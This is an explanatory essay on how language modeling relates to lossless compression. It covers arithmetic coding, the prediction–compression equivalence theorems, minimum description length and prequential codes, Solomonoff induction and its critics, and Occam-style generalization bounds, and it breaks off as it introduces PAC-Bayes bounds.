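# Language models as compressors: what the view implies about generalization and agency

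## How predicting text is the same as compressing it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A lossless compressor, the kind of program that makes ZIP files, rewrites a file in fewer bits so that another program can restore the original exactly. Mathematicians have known how to turn a good predictor into a good compressor since Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. In the 2020s the connection became a slogan, "language modeling is compression", and people began to conclude from it that language models cope with new cases because they have found short descriptions of old ones, that compression is intelligence, or that a model is "only" a compressor and therefore cannot have goals. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what the mathematics establishes, and that result is exact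 but fairly narrow.

### From probabilities to bits

Language models do not work on letters directly. A tokenizer, a separate piece of software, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Multiplying along the text gives the probability of a whole document:

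$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=p(x_1)\cdot p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}).$$

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This reduces the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1, a token given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3, and a token given probability 1 has a loss of 0.

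Those contributions are numbers of bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the derivation in its plainest form. The quantity $-\log_2 p$ is the smallest number of bits that will encode a token for a receiver who has the same model. Summing it over a document gives the document's code length, the number of bits needed to write the document down so that the receiver can recover it exactly. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the training loss. So the loss that engineers watch during pretraining is already a compression rate in bits per token, although nobody involved is producing a compressed file. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

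Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. Take a string of three tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The code length is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, the log loss is 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Suppose a different tokenizer cuts the same text into two tokens, and a model using it gives the text the same overall probability of 1/64. The code length is still 6 bits, but the log loss rises to 3 bits per token and the perplexity to 8. This is why perplexities from different model families are hard to compare, a problem Zvi Mowshowitz raised in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of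 English*, avoided it by measuring context in characters instead of tokens, counting four to five characters per token.

How low can the loss go? The answer is the entropy of the source, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the *true* probabilities. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip. A model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 has a log loss of 1 bit on that coin, so it wastes 0.53 bits per flip. In general

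$$\text{log loss}=\text{entropy}+\text{excess},$$

where the excess, which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Shannon's source coding theorem puts the same floor under compression. No code that a receiver can unambiguously decode has an average length below the entropy, and, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, recount, Shannon's own construction comes within one bit of it.

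The entropy, which is the floor on average code length, is easy to compute for a coin, but nobody knows its value for English. A model's code length on real text gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and Scheibner and colleagues found that this bound keeps falling as the model sees more context. Shannon had interpreted experiments with human guessers as a sign that predictability levels off after about 100 characters. The four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested on a large collection of web pages showed no levelling off up to about 10,000 characters, though poetry did seem to reach a plateau. The theorems below rely heavily on the phrase "within so many bits of optimal", which is well defined for real text, but nobody can currently measure that distance.

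### Arithmetic coding on three tokens

The formula $-\log_2 p$ often gives a fractional number of bits, but a file can only contain whole bits. A token with probability 0.9 has a code length of 0.15 bits, yet a code that encoded each token separately would need at least one bit for it. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, solves this problem by assigning a single codeword to the entire string.

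To encode the string whose tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, in a fixed order, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. Suppose the actual first token has the upper half, from 1/2 to 1. The encoder keeps that slice, runs the model again to get the probabilities for the second token, and divides the slice in the same way. The second token gets a quarter of that half, a slice 1/8 wide, say from 3/4 to 7/8. The third token gets an eighth of that, say from 51/64 to 52/64.

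No other string of three tokens leads to this slice, so any number inside it identifies the string. The slice's width is the product of the three probabilities, 1/64, so specifying a number inside it takes about $\log_2 64 = 6$ binary digits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses a version of the method in which the encoder takes the midpoint of the slice, here 103/128, and writes down its first $\lceil -\log_2 p\rceil + 1$ binary digits. With $p = 1/64$, that gives the seven digits 1100111.

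The seventh digit is unnecessary here because the six digits 110011 already pick out exactly the numbers from 51/64 to 52/64. Most slices don't line up this neatly with binary fractions, so the encoder needs a little more precision to specify a range that lies entirely inside the slice. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the four-letter string "AIXI". After the last letter, the encoder has produced 0101, which still fits three different final letters, so it has to continue to 0101010 to leave only one.

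The decoder repeats the encoder's steps with the same model. It finds the number 103/128 in the upper half of the interval, which identifies the first token. It then feeds that token to the model to get the next division, and continues until the string is complete. The decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. Goldberg and colleagues point out that these probabilities don't have to be good, because a poor model makes the file longer without corrupting it.

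Arithmetic coding has an overhead of less than two bits for the whole document, however long it is, because it rounds only once, at the end. (Computers with finite precision add a further amount, which Delétang and colleagues describe as negligible.) It also needs much less computation than Shannon's original construction, which had to sort every possible message by its probability and so was impractical for anything as long as a paragraph. An arithmetic coder needs only the model's probabilities at each step of the actual text. A few lines of code can therefore turn any language model into a working compressor, whose files are within two bits of the length implied by the model's log loss.

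### The exact equivalence

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Delétang and colleagues used a method that works with any compressor, such as gzip. They compressed the text so far, compressed it again with each candidate token added, and gave more probability to the candidates that lengthened the file least. The resulting predictions are approximate, with small errors at every token. File sizes come in whole bits, so the difference between two of them can represent odds of 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 but not 3 to 2, which are the correct odds for a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The errors add up in proportion to the length of the document.

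Mazor and colleagues found the condition under which a clean conversion exists. Let $D$ be a source of whole documents. A predictor is within $d$ bits of optimal if its expected loss, summed over a document, exceeds the entropy of $D$ by at most $d$. A compressor is within $d$ bits of optimal if the expected length of its output exceeds the entropy by at most $d$. A compressor is order-preserving, or monotone, if it keeps dictionary order: whenever one document comes before another alphabetically, its compressed form comes first too. Arithmetic coding has this property, because it lays out the slices in order. With all programs restricted to a reasonable running time (polynomial in the length of the document), the theorem has two halves:

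- From a predictor within $d$ bits of optimal one can build an order-preserving compressor within $d+2$ bits of optimal.
- From an order-preserving compressor within $d$ bits of optimal one can build a predictor within $d$ bits of optimal.

The first half follows from arithmetic coding, and the 2 is that method's overhead in bits. The overhead hardly matters in practice because $d$ counts bits over a whole document. For example, if a model is 0.1 bits per token worse than the best possible model, its $d$ is 100 on documents of 1,000 tokens.

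The second half runs the decompressor on random bits. If a document has a codeword of length $L$, a run of coin flips begins with that codeword with probability $2^{-L}$, so the decompressor produces that document with at least that probability. The log loss on the document therefore never exceeds the length of its codeword. If the compressor also preserves dictionary order, we can extract probabilities for single tokens. Documents that begin with the same words are next to each other in dictionary order, so the random bit strings that lead to them form one unbroken block. Two binary searches find the ends of the block, and its size gives the probability of the opening words. Dividing the probability of the opening words followed by a given token by the probability of the opening words alone gives the probability that this token comes next.

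Without order, the block breaks into scattered pieces that no quick search can measure. Mazor and colleagues proved that no other fast method can do the job either if one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly run backwards. Nobody has proved that they exist (a proof would settle the P versus NP question), but modern cryptography assumes that they do.

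The counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Such generators can be built from one-way functions. Let each document consist of the generator's output followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can rerun the generator, and this reaches the entropy of $n$ bits exactly. A predictor has to read from left to right, and the output looks like noise to any efficient program. An efficient predictor therefore loses about $2n$ bits on the output and ends up at least roughly $n$ bits above the optimum. The gap grows with document length. If the seed comes first, the gap disappears, because the predictor loses $n$ bits on the seed and can then compute the output and predict it with certainty.

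Something similar can occur in real text, such as a page that prints a very large number and then its two prime factors. A compressor could store just the factors and multiply them to recover the number. A predictor has no basis for predicting the number's digits and, if factoring is infeasible at that size, little basis for predicting the first factor either. Ordinary prose probably contains little of this, though mathematics and code contain some.

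The gap comes entirely from limits on computation. Goldberg and colleagues show that when running time does not count, any code in which no codeword begins another (a prefix-free code) defines a probability distribution. Each document has weight $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its codeword in bits, and a code close to the entropy gives a distribution close to the true one. This argument does not need the order condition. Mazor and colleagues can also drop that condition, with a small statistical error, if there are no one-way functions, not even ones that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but not necessarily at all of them.

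"Language modeling is compression" holds up well, because every language model is a compressor and training it to predict is training it to compress. The converse, "compression is language modeling", holds only if the compressor preserves order or unlimited computing is available. Mazor and colleagues take this to explain why researchers have built excellent compressors out of language models but only feeble language models out of compressors. That may be part of the explanation, but the usual compressors also use far less computing power, as Mazor and colleagues mention. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, gzip reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3 percent of their size, or about 2.6 bits per byte. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, reduced them to 8.9 percent, or about 0.7 bits per byte, not counting the space the weights take up. Even if gzip preserved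 order perfectly and nothing was lost in converting it to a predictor, the predictor would have the same loss as gzip and so would be a bad language model.

### How the idea reached the AI laboratories

Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy and the source coding theorem, and a 1951 sequel estimated the entropy of printed English by having people guess the next letter of a text. Scheibner and colleagues remark that language models now train on essentially the same task. In 2006 Marcus Hutter set up a cash prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing human knowledge well requires something like intelligence. Related contests still run, including the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which uses the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports compressing that file to 105.39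 megabytes, including the decoder and its pretrained weights, with a neural network as the only predictor. In a 2023 talk, "An Observation on Generalization", Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used compression to explain how learning from unlabeled data can help with tasks that nobody specified in advance. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by his successor Pachocki (2026), describes the process behind modern AI as "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data. OpenAI published its own loss figures for 13 models with that essay (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

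### Three claims in one slogan

Between Shannon and Pachocki, the slogan that prediction is compression gained meanings that go beyond the mathematics. People who use it may mean that log loss is a code length, that short descriptions generalize, or that a compressor is nothing more than a compressor. Only the first claim is a theorem about language models as such. It holds for any model, trained or untrained, on any text to which the model gives a probability above zero, regardless of where the text came from. It also requires that the receiver already have the model.

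Delétang and colleagues state in a single line, citing Hutter, that "a model that compresses well generalizes well". This is a claim about learning, namely that whoever finds a short description of the data seen so far will also do well on unseen data. There are theorems in this area, but they have conditions that a low log loss on the training text does not satisfy by itself. A model that has memorized its training text word for word gives every token of that text a probability of 1, so the code length is zero, but the model may be useless on new text. The description looks short only because the code length leaves out the bits needed to describe the model.

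The theorem relates only probabilities to file lengths, so it doesn't establish whether a compressor is nothing more than a compressor. Two programs that output the same probabilities produce the same compressed file, however they compute those probabilities, so we can't infer from the file's length what else either program is doing.

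## Counting the model as part of the description

If a decompressor already contains a file, the compressed version only needs to identify which file to print. A joke program called *Better Archiver with Recursive Functionality (BARF)* compresses each of the 14 files in the Calgary corpus, an old test set for compressors, to one byte. One byte can distinguish at most 256 files, so nearly all the information about those 14 must be in the program itself, which is about a megabyte long. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* prevents this by adding the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file. In its March 2026 ranking, on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, BARF is second to last with a total of 759 million bytes, compared with 323 million for gzip.

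A language model has much more room for stored text. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, enough to hold that Wikipedia file 14 times. A low log loss on the file is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model has found regularities in the text.

### Two-part codes

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that makes the description of model plus data shortest. The most direct way to apply it is a two-part code, which first states the model and then states the data with the model's help:

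$$L_{\text{two-part}}(x)=\min_{\theta}\big[L(\theta)-\log_2 p_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L(\theta)$ for the number of bits it takes to write them down.

A coin is flipped 1,000 times and comes up heads 900 times. Recording the flips without a model takes 1,000 bits. A model with a single weight, a 0.9 probability of heads, reduces the data to 469 bits. Stating that weight takes about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible counts of heads, so the total is about 479. A model that lists every flip reduces the data to zero bits but takes 1,000 bits to state, so the total is still 1,000 because the bits have only moved from the data to the model.

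Neural networks look like poor compressors by this measure. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagined a sender who has 50,000 small photographs and their labels from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten classes, and a receiver who has only the photographs. Sending the labels without a model takes $50{,}000\times\log_2 10$ bits, or 166 kilobits. Sending a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32,000 kilobits, before any labels are sent. The best published methods for shrinking trained networks still needed over 14,000 kilobits for the weights alone, 83 times as many as sending the labels without a model. Yet such networks classified 93 percent of new photographs correctly.

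A two-part code length is only an upper bound, since it depends on how the sender encodes the weights. An inefficient encoding can make a simple model look complicated, so a long code doesn't prove that these networks have learned too little to justify the bits needed to describe them.

### What happens to large models when the weights count

Delétang and colleagues, whose gzip and Llama 2 figures for Wikipedia appear earlier, ran the same comparison on other kinds of data. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale patches of photographs, recorded speech and random bytes. For the language models, they cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. They also trained three small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original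 size. The last column adds the model's weights to the compressed size, at two bytes per weight.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes | Wikipedia, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 200,000 weights | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 800,000 weights | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 | 200.1 | 21.9 |
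| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

Delétang and colleagues' best-known result is that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on text, compressed images and speech better than PNG and FLAC, which engineers designed for images and for sound. In their abstract, they report that Chinchilla compressed the image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 percent, but their detailed results list 48.0 and 21.0 percent. Both pairs of figures beat PNG's 58.5 percent and FLAC's 30.3 percent. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the pattern of the bytes from the earlier part of each piece, with no change to its weights.

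Counting the weights reverses the ranking. Llama 2 goes from 8.9 percent of the Wikipedia file's size to 1,408.9 percent, because its 14 gigabytes of weights are now counted against one gigabyte of text. Compressing the weights helps little: gzip and LZMA2 took only about a tenth off those of a 38-million-weight transformer. For any given amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which each extra weight adds more to the total than it removes from the compressed data. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models as large as Llama 2 or Chinchilla need terabytes of data before they beat ordinary compressors on this measure. The text used in pretraining does run to terabytes, which makes this requirement less damning.

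The small transformers show that a model can give a short description of one kind of data and still make confident errors on another. Counting their weights adds less than one percentage point to their compression rates, so the 3.2-million-weight model is the best compressor of Wikipedia in the table under two-part accounting, even though nine tenths of the file was new to it. The same model more than doubled the size of the images, and its output for speech was longer than its output for random noise. It averaged about 17 bits per byte on images, while a predictor that ignored its input and gave all 256 byte values equal probability would have used 8. The largest of the three transformers was the best of them on Wikipedia and the worst on both images and speech.

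In July 2026, Greene measured newer models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Two of the three test texts came out about a year after the weights did, so the weights are unlikely to contain them. The general-purpose compressor zstd reduced a megabyte of 2026 news to 2.47 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model (600 million weights) to 0.80, and a model with 14 billion weights to 0.60. The larger model reduced *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a partly invented language, to 1.87. Greene then added the weights to the compressed size, counting one byte for each. This raised the total for the news text to 4,801 bits per byte with the smallest model and 112,001 with the larger one, compared with 8 for an uncompressed file. The smallest model saves 1.67 bits per byte over zstd and its weights take 4.8 billion bits, so its total size would match zstd's after about 2.88 gigabytes of similar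 news.

Testing a model on text written after it was trained prevents it from scoring well by storing the test text in its weights, so the weights need not be counted. But a low code length on new text shows only that the model predicts that kind of text well, not how short a description of the training data it provides. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting the weights is an elegant way to prevent memorization, but that it excludes the large models behind modern AI's progress.

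### Prequential codes

It is possible to charge for the model without ever transmitting it. In a prequential code, the sender and the receiver begin with the same untrained network, the same random seed and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network. Once the receiver has decoded that batch, both of them train on it, and because training is deterministic they end up with identical weights. The sender encodes the second batch with the improved network, and so on. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th batch and $\theta_{t-1}$ the weights after training on all the batches before it, then

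$$L_{\text{preq}}(x)=c+\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is the length of the training program, typically a few kilobytes.

Each term in the sum is the training loss at step $t$ times the number of tokens in the batch, both of which engineers already record. On a plot of loss against tokens seen, the sum is the area under the curve. In *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) searched for a weighting of the training examples that would minimize this area, and a small transformer trained that way learned 2.4 times faster. The area equals the code length only if every batch is new when the program computes its loss. On a second pass through the same data, the loss partly reflects memorization, so the area is no longer the length of any message.

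Memorizing doesn't help under this code, because each item must be encoded at full length the first time it appears. Random labels almost certainly can't be compressed by more than a few bits, even though an ordinary image network can learn to reproduce them on its training pictures with 100 percent accuracy and reach a low final training loss. Blier and Ollivier give a counting argument for this limit, which applies to any method. There are too few short programs to cover all the possible labelings, so for $n$ random labels in $K$ classes, the chance that any code gets below $n\log_2 K-\delta-1$ bits is at most $2^{-\delta}$. The chance of saving more than 21 bits on the whole set is therefore at most about one in a million.

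The results are different for real labels. Blier and Ollivier obtained a prequential length of 45.3 kilobits for the CIFAR-10 labels, 27 percent of the length without a model, with a network that classified 93 percent of new pictures correctly. The labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, shrank from 199 kilobits to 4.1. Another method, which trains the network to minimize a description length directly, only reached 89 kilobits on CIFAR-10, and its network classified fewer than 70 percent of new pictures correctly. So the two-part figure of 14,000 kilobits reflected the encoding of the weights more than the complexity of what the networks had learned.

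The total can also be split into a part for the data and a part for the model. Suppose four batches of 1,000 tokens take 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits per token to encode as they arrive, for a total of 24,000 bits. If the final model assigns 4 bits per token to all four, the data given the model take 16,000 bits. The other 8,000 bits are the part needed to convey the model, and on the plot they form the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area as its estimate of the model's description length.

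The estimate needs justification because the message encodes only data, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that the upper area is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights to a receiver who has the inputs and knows how likely training is to produce each possible set of weights. The theorem assumes that the network fits its training labels well and that the weights do not come close to identifying those labels uniquely, so it can fail for networks that underfit or memorize heavily. Yang and colleagues could not check the assumption directly, but they found that the upper area correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance in 540 image classifiers. They have not tried it on language models. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same estimate to measure how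 much structure a computer with limited power can extract from data, calls the estimate useful but not rigorous.

A prequential length also depends on how fast the network learns. After 1,000 pictures, Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network was already encoding new labels in fewer bits than the no-model code, but it needed 5,000 pictures to make up for the extra bits it had used on the early labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

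Another weakness is that the code transmits the exact data, including noise, however little the model learns from them. *Requential Coding* (2026) avoids this by training the model on data it generates itself. At each step the model proposes several batches, a stronger teacher model selects one, and the message records only which one. The receiver can generate the same proposals and train on the same batch. Where the two models already agree, the selection carries little information, so the length of the code does not depend on the number of weights or the randomness of the data.

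A compressor can also combine stored weights with learning as it processes a file. tufazip reduced the Wikipedia file to 105.39 megabytes and ranked second on the Large Text Compression Benchmark when it entered in September 2026. It uses a transformer with 163 million weights. At two bytes each, those weights would take 326 megabytes, about three times the size of the whole archive. The archive instead contains a much smaller pretrained network, compressed to 4.33 megabytes. The program copies this network's two trained layers to make twelve, which continue learning as the program processes the file. The decoder rebuilds the large network by repeating this learning.

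This approach is slow. In Mahoney's ranking from before tufazip, the top program was nncp, which also used a transformer. It took about 2.8 days to compress the file and nearly as long to decompress it, because the decompressor has to repeat the training. gzip compressed the same file in under two minutes and decompressed it in 17 seconds.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff predictor

A two-part code and a prequential code both amount to a program that prints the data, so neither can be shorter than the shortest such program. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A million digits of pi have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program computes them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be printed by a program more than 10 bits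 shorter than the string.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But then a program of perhaps a few thousand bits would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the idea of short programs into a method of prediction. Instead of looking for the single best program, the Solomonoff predictor averages over all of them. Let $p_1,p_2,\dots$ be all the predictors that anyone could program, and give predictor $i$ a prior weight $w(i)=2^{-\ell(i)}$, where $\ell(i)$ is the length of its program in bits. With a suitable way of writing programs, these weights add up to at most one. The probability of a string $x$ is then

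$$S(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,p_i(x).$$

This predictor is never much worse than any of its members. All the terms in the sum are positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them: $S(x)\ge w(i)\,p_i(x)$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 S(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 p_i(x)\;-\;\log_2 w(i).$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss on $x$, and the first term on the right is predictor $i$'s total loss. The mixture's extra loss, called regret, is therefore at most $-\log_2 w(i)$ on every string, regardless of length. With Solomonoff's weights, this bound is $\ell(i)$ bits, so the right side is the two-part code length for predictor $i$.

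A small example is a mixture of two predictors for the coin above, each with weight 1/2. One always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.5. The first has the lower loss, 469 bits on the 1,000 flips. The mixture's loss is at most 470 bits, even though its initial weights favor neither predictor. Now suppose the full mixture includes an 8,000-bit program that is an excellent predictor of English. Over a million tokens, the mixture's loss would be at most 0.008 bits per token higher than that program's, and over a billion tokens the difference would be negligible.

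### Sterkenburg's objections

In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) disputes two claims that enthusiasts make about this bound. The first is that it solves the philosophical problem of how to justify inference from past to future. The second is that it is a gold standard that machine learning approaches as its resources grow.

One problem is that no one could program the mixture. This follows from Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Given any such predictor, a program can run it at each step and output a symbol to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor's loss is at least one bit on every symbol, so it never learns the sequence. The argument applies to every language model. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000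 tokens, a program that always picks the model's least likely token produces a text on which the loss is at least 16.6 bits on every token.

Leonid Levin found a partial solution around 1970 by admitting programs that may at some point stop producing output. A computer can list all of these programs, and their mixture belongs to the same class, so the bound still holds. A program can also approximate the mixture's probability for any whole string from below, getting steadily closer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows with a variant of Putnam's argument that no program can approximate the predictions in the same way. Producing an actual forecast requires stopping the calculation at some point, and if a computable rule decides when to stop, Putnam's argument applies to the resulting predictor.

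Sterkenburg's second complaint concerns the programming language used to measure length. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This difference matters less as strings get longer, but for any given string it can be arbitrarily large, because one can always design a language in which a very short program prints exactly that string. (BARF is in effect such a language for the Calgary corpus.) The same freedom undermines the talk of approximation, because one can choose a language and a limit on running time that make any computable predictor, even one built from gzip, count as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal.

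Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory vindicates Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The derivation of the bound requires only that every predictor has positive weight and that the weights add up to at most one. It doesn't require shorter programs to get more weight. The weights do affect how quickly the mixture can match each predictor. For a predictor with a weight of $2^{-8000}$, the mixture may incur up to 8,000 bits of extra loss. The guarantee is therefore valuable for predictors that are short in the chosen language, but this leaves open which language to choose.

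### Do networks favor simple functions?

People who bring Solomonoff into discussions of deep learning can accept much of this, because their main evidence comes from networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a small network with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. The 128 possible input combinations allow $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They drew the weights at random, without training, and recorded which function each network computed. Some functions were far more probable than others, and all the highly probable ones were simple, meaning that a method from the same family as gzip could compress their list of 128 outputs well. When they trained such networks on various target functions, errors on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target.

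Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function falls off roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is the function's complexity as measured by a compressor. How the weights are drawn hardly matters. This looks much like Solomonoff's weighting. But the bias toward simple functions disappears in what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and in the extreme case every function becomes equally likely. The bias is therefore common in networks, but having many layers and weights doesn't guarantee it.

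A bias of this kind helps only if it fits real data. The no free lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms do equally badly when averaged over every conceivable problem, so none can do well on all of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the problems people care about are a tiny and unusual selection. Nearly all conceivable datasets are incompressible noise, while real ones share a good deal of structure that suits the biases of neural networks. Wilson (2025) builds on this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommending a very flexible model with a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. The Solomonoff predictor is the extreme case, with no limit on the number or size of its hypotheses, and it shows that an enormous number of parameters need not lead to overfitting. Wilson adds that compressible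 models come with guarantees on their expected error.

Sterkenburg accepts the experimental finding as interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating a gzip-like measure as a stand-in for *the* universal measure of simplicity. The two can differ greatly. Gzip compresses the digits of pi no better than random digits, although pi's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, so a network biased toward what gzip can compress would have no particular bias toward pi. On this view, the experiments identify one bias among many possible ones, and the useful work is to find out which data it suits. Mingard and colleagues are fairly careful here and claim only a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's method.

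Sterkenburg seems to have the stronger argument about Solomonoff, but it doesn't refute the claim that many networks lean toward simple functions. How far that claim extends to language models is harder to judge, because the cleanest evidence comes from untrained networks with seven inputs, and training adds strong preferences of its own. The transformer that learned Wikipedia best more than doubled the size of image patches, whereas giving every byte the same probability, which is about the simplest way to predict, would have left their size unchanged.

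## Guarantees for new text from the same source

If a model has a short description and fits a large amount of data, it is likely to fit new data from the same source too. The reason is that there are so few short descriptions that one of them is unlikely to fit that much data by luck. Goldberg and colleagues present this argument as the formal version of Occam's razor. The guarantee does not require the world to be simple, and it holds in any programming language, provided that people choose the language before they see the data.

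### The Occam bound

Take any loss that lies between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's error rate. The training loss is its average over $n$ samples drawn independently from some source, and the true loss is its average over everything the source could produce. Suppose someone fixes a model before seeing the samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the training loss looks too good by more than some amount $\varepsilon$:

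$$\Pr[\text{true loss}-\text{training loss}>\varepsilon]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 million samples, there is only about a 1 percent chance that the gap exceeds 0.00015.

Training breaks this argument because it picks the model after looking at the samples. With enough models to choose from, one of them will fit by luck. The remedy is to divide the allowed chance of failure, $d$, among all the models in advance. Choose an encoding in which no codeword begins another, and let $L$ be the number of bits it uses for a given model. That model gets a share of $d\cdot2^{-L}$. In such an encoding the numbers $2^{-L}$ add up to at most one, so the shares add up to at most $d$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a model's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-d$, every model satisfies

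$$\text{true loss}\le\text{training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

Since this holds for all models at once, it holds for whichever one the training program picks, however that program works.

If $n$ is 100 million and $d$ is 0.01, the numerator for a model that takes one million bits to describe is about 693,000. Dividing by 200 million gives 0.0035, and the square root is about 0.06. If the model has a training error of 2 percent, its true error is therefore at most about 8 percent. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take 112 billion bits, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 20. Because the loss is always between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees nothing, and researchers call it vacuous.

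The gap depends almost entirely on the number of bits of description per sample. It reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per sample and 0.1 at about 0.029. The value of $d$ hardly matters, because lowering the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the gap only as much as adding 13 bits to the description would.

The bound also gives a sensible result for memorization. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a model stores them at one bit per sample. Its training error is zero, but the bound allows a true error of up to 0.59, and the actual error is 0.5. A vacuous bound may only mean that the encoding is inefficient, so it isn't evidence that a model generalizes badly.

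Sterkenburg's objection to Solomonoff, that the choice of programming language is arbitrary, matters less here because any encoding fixed in advance gives a valid bound. A poor choice makes the bound weaker, not false. The theorem doesn't cover encodings designed after seeing the data, like BARF's one-byte codes for the Calgary files.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one model to a spread of models. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over models chosen before seeing the data, called the prior, and let $Q$ be the distribution that training produces. In a common version, the average true loss of models drawn from $Q$ exceeds their average training loss by at most

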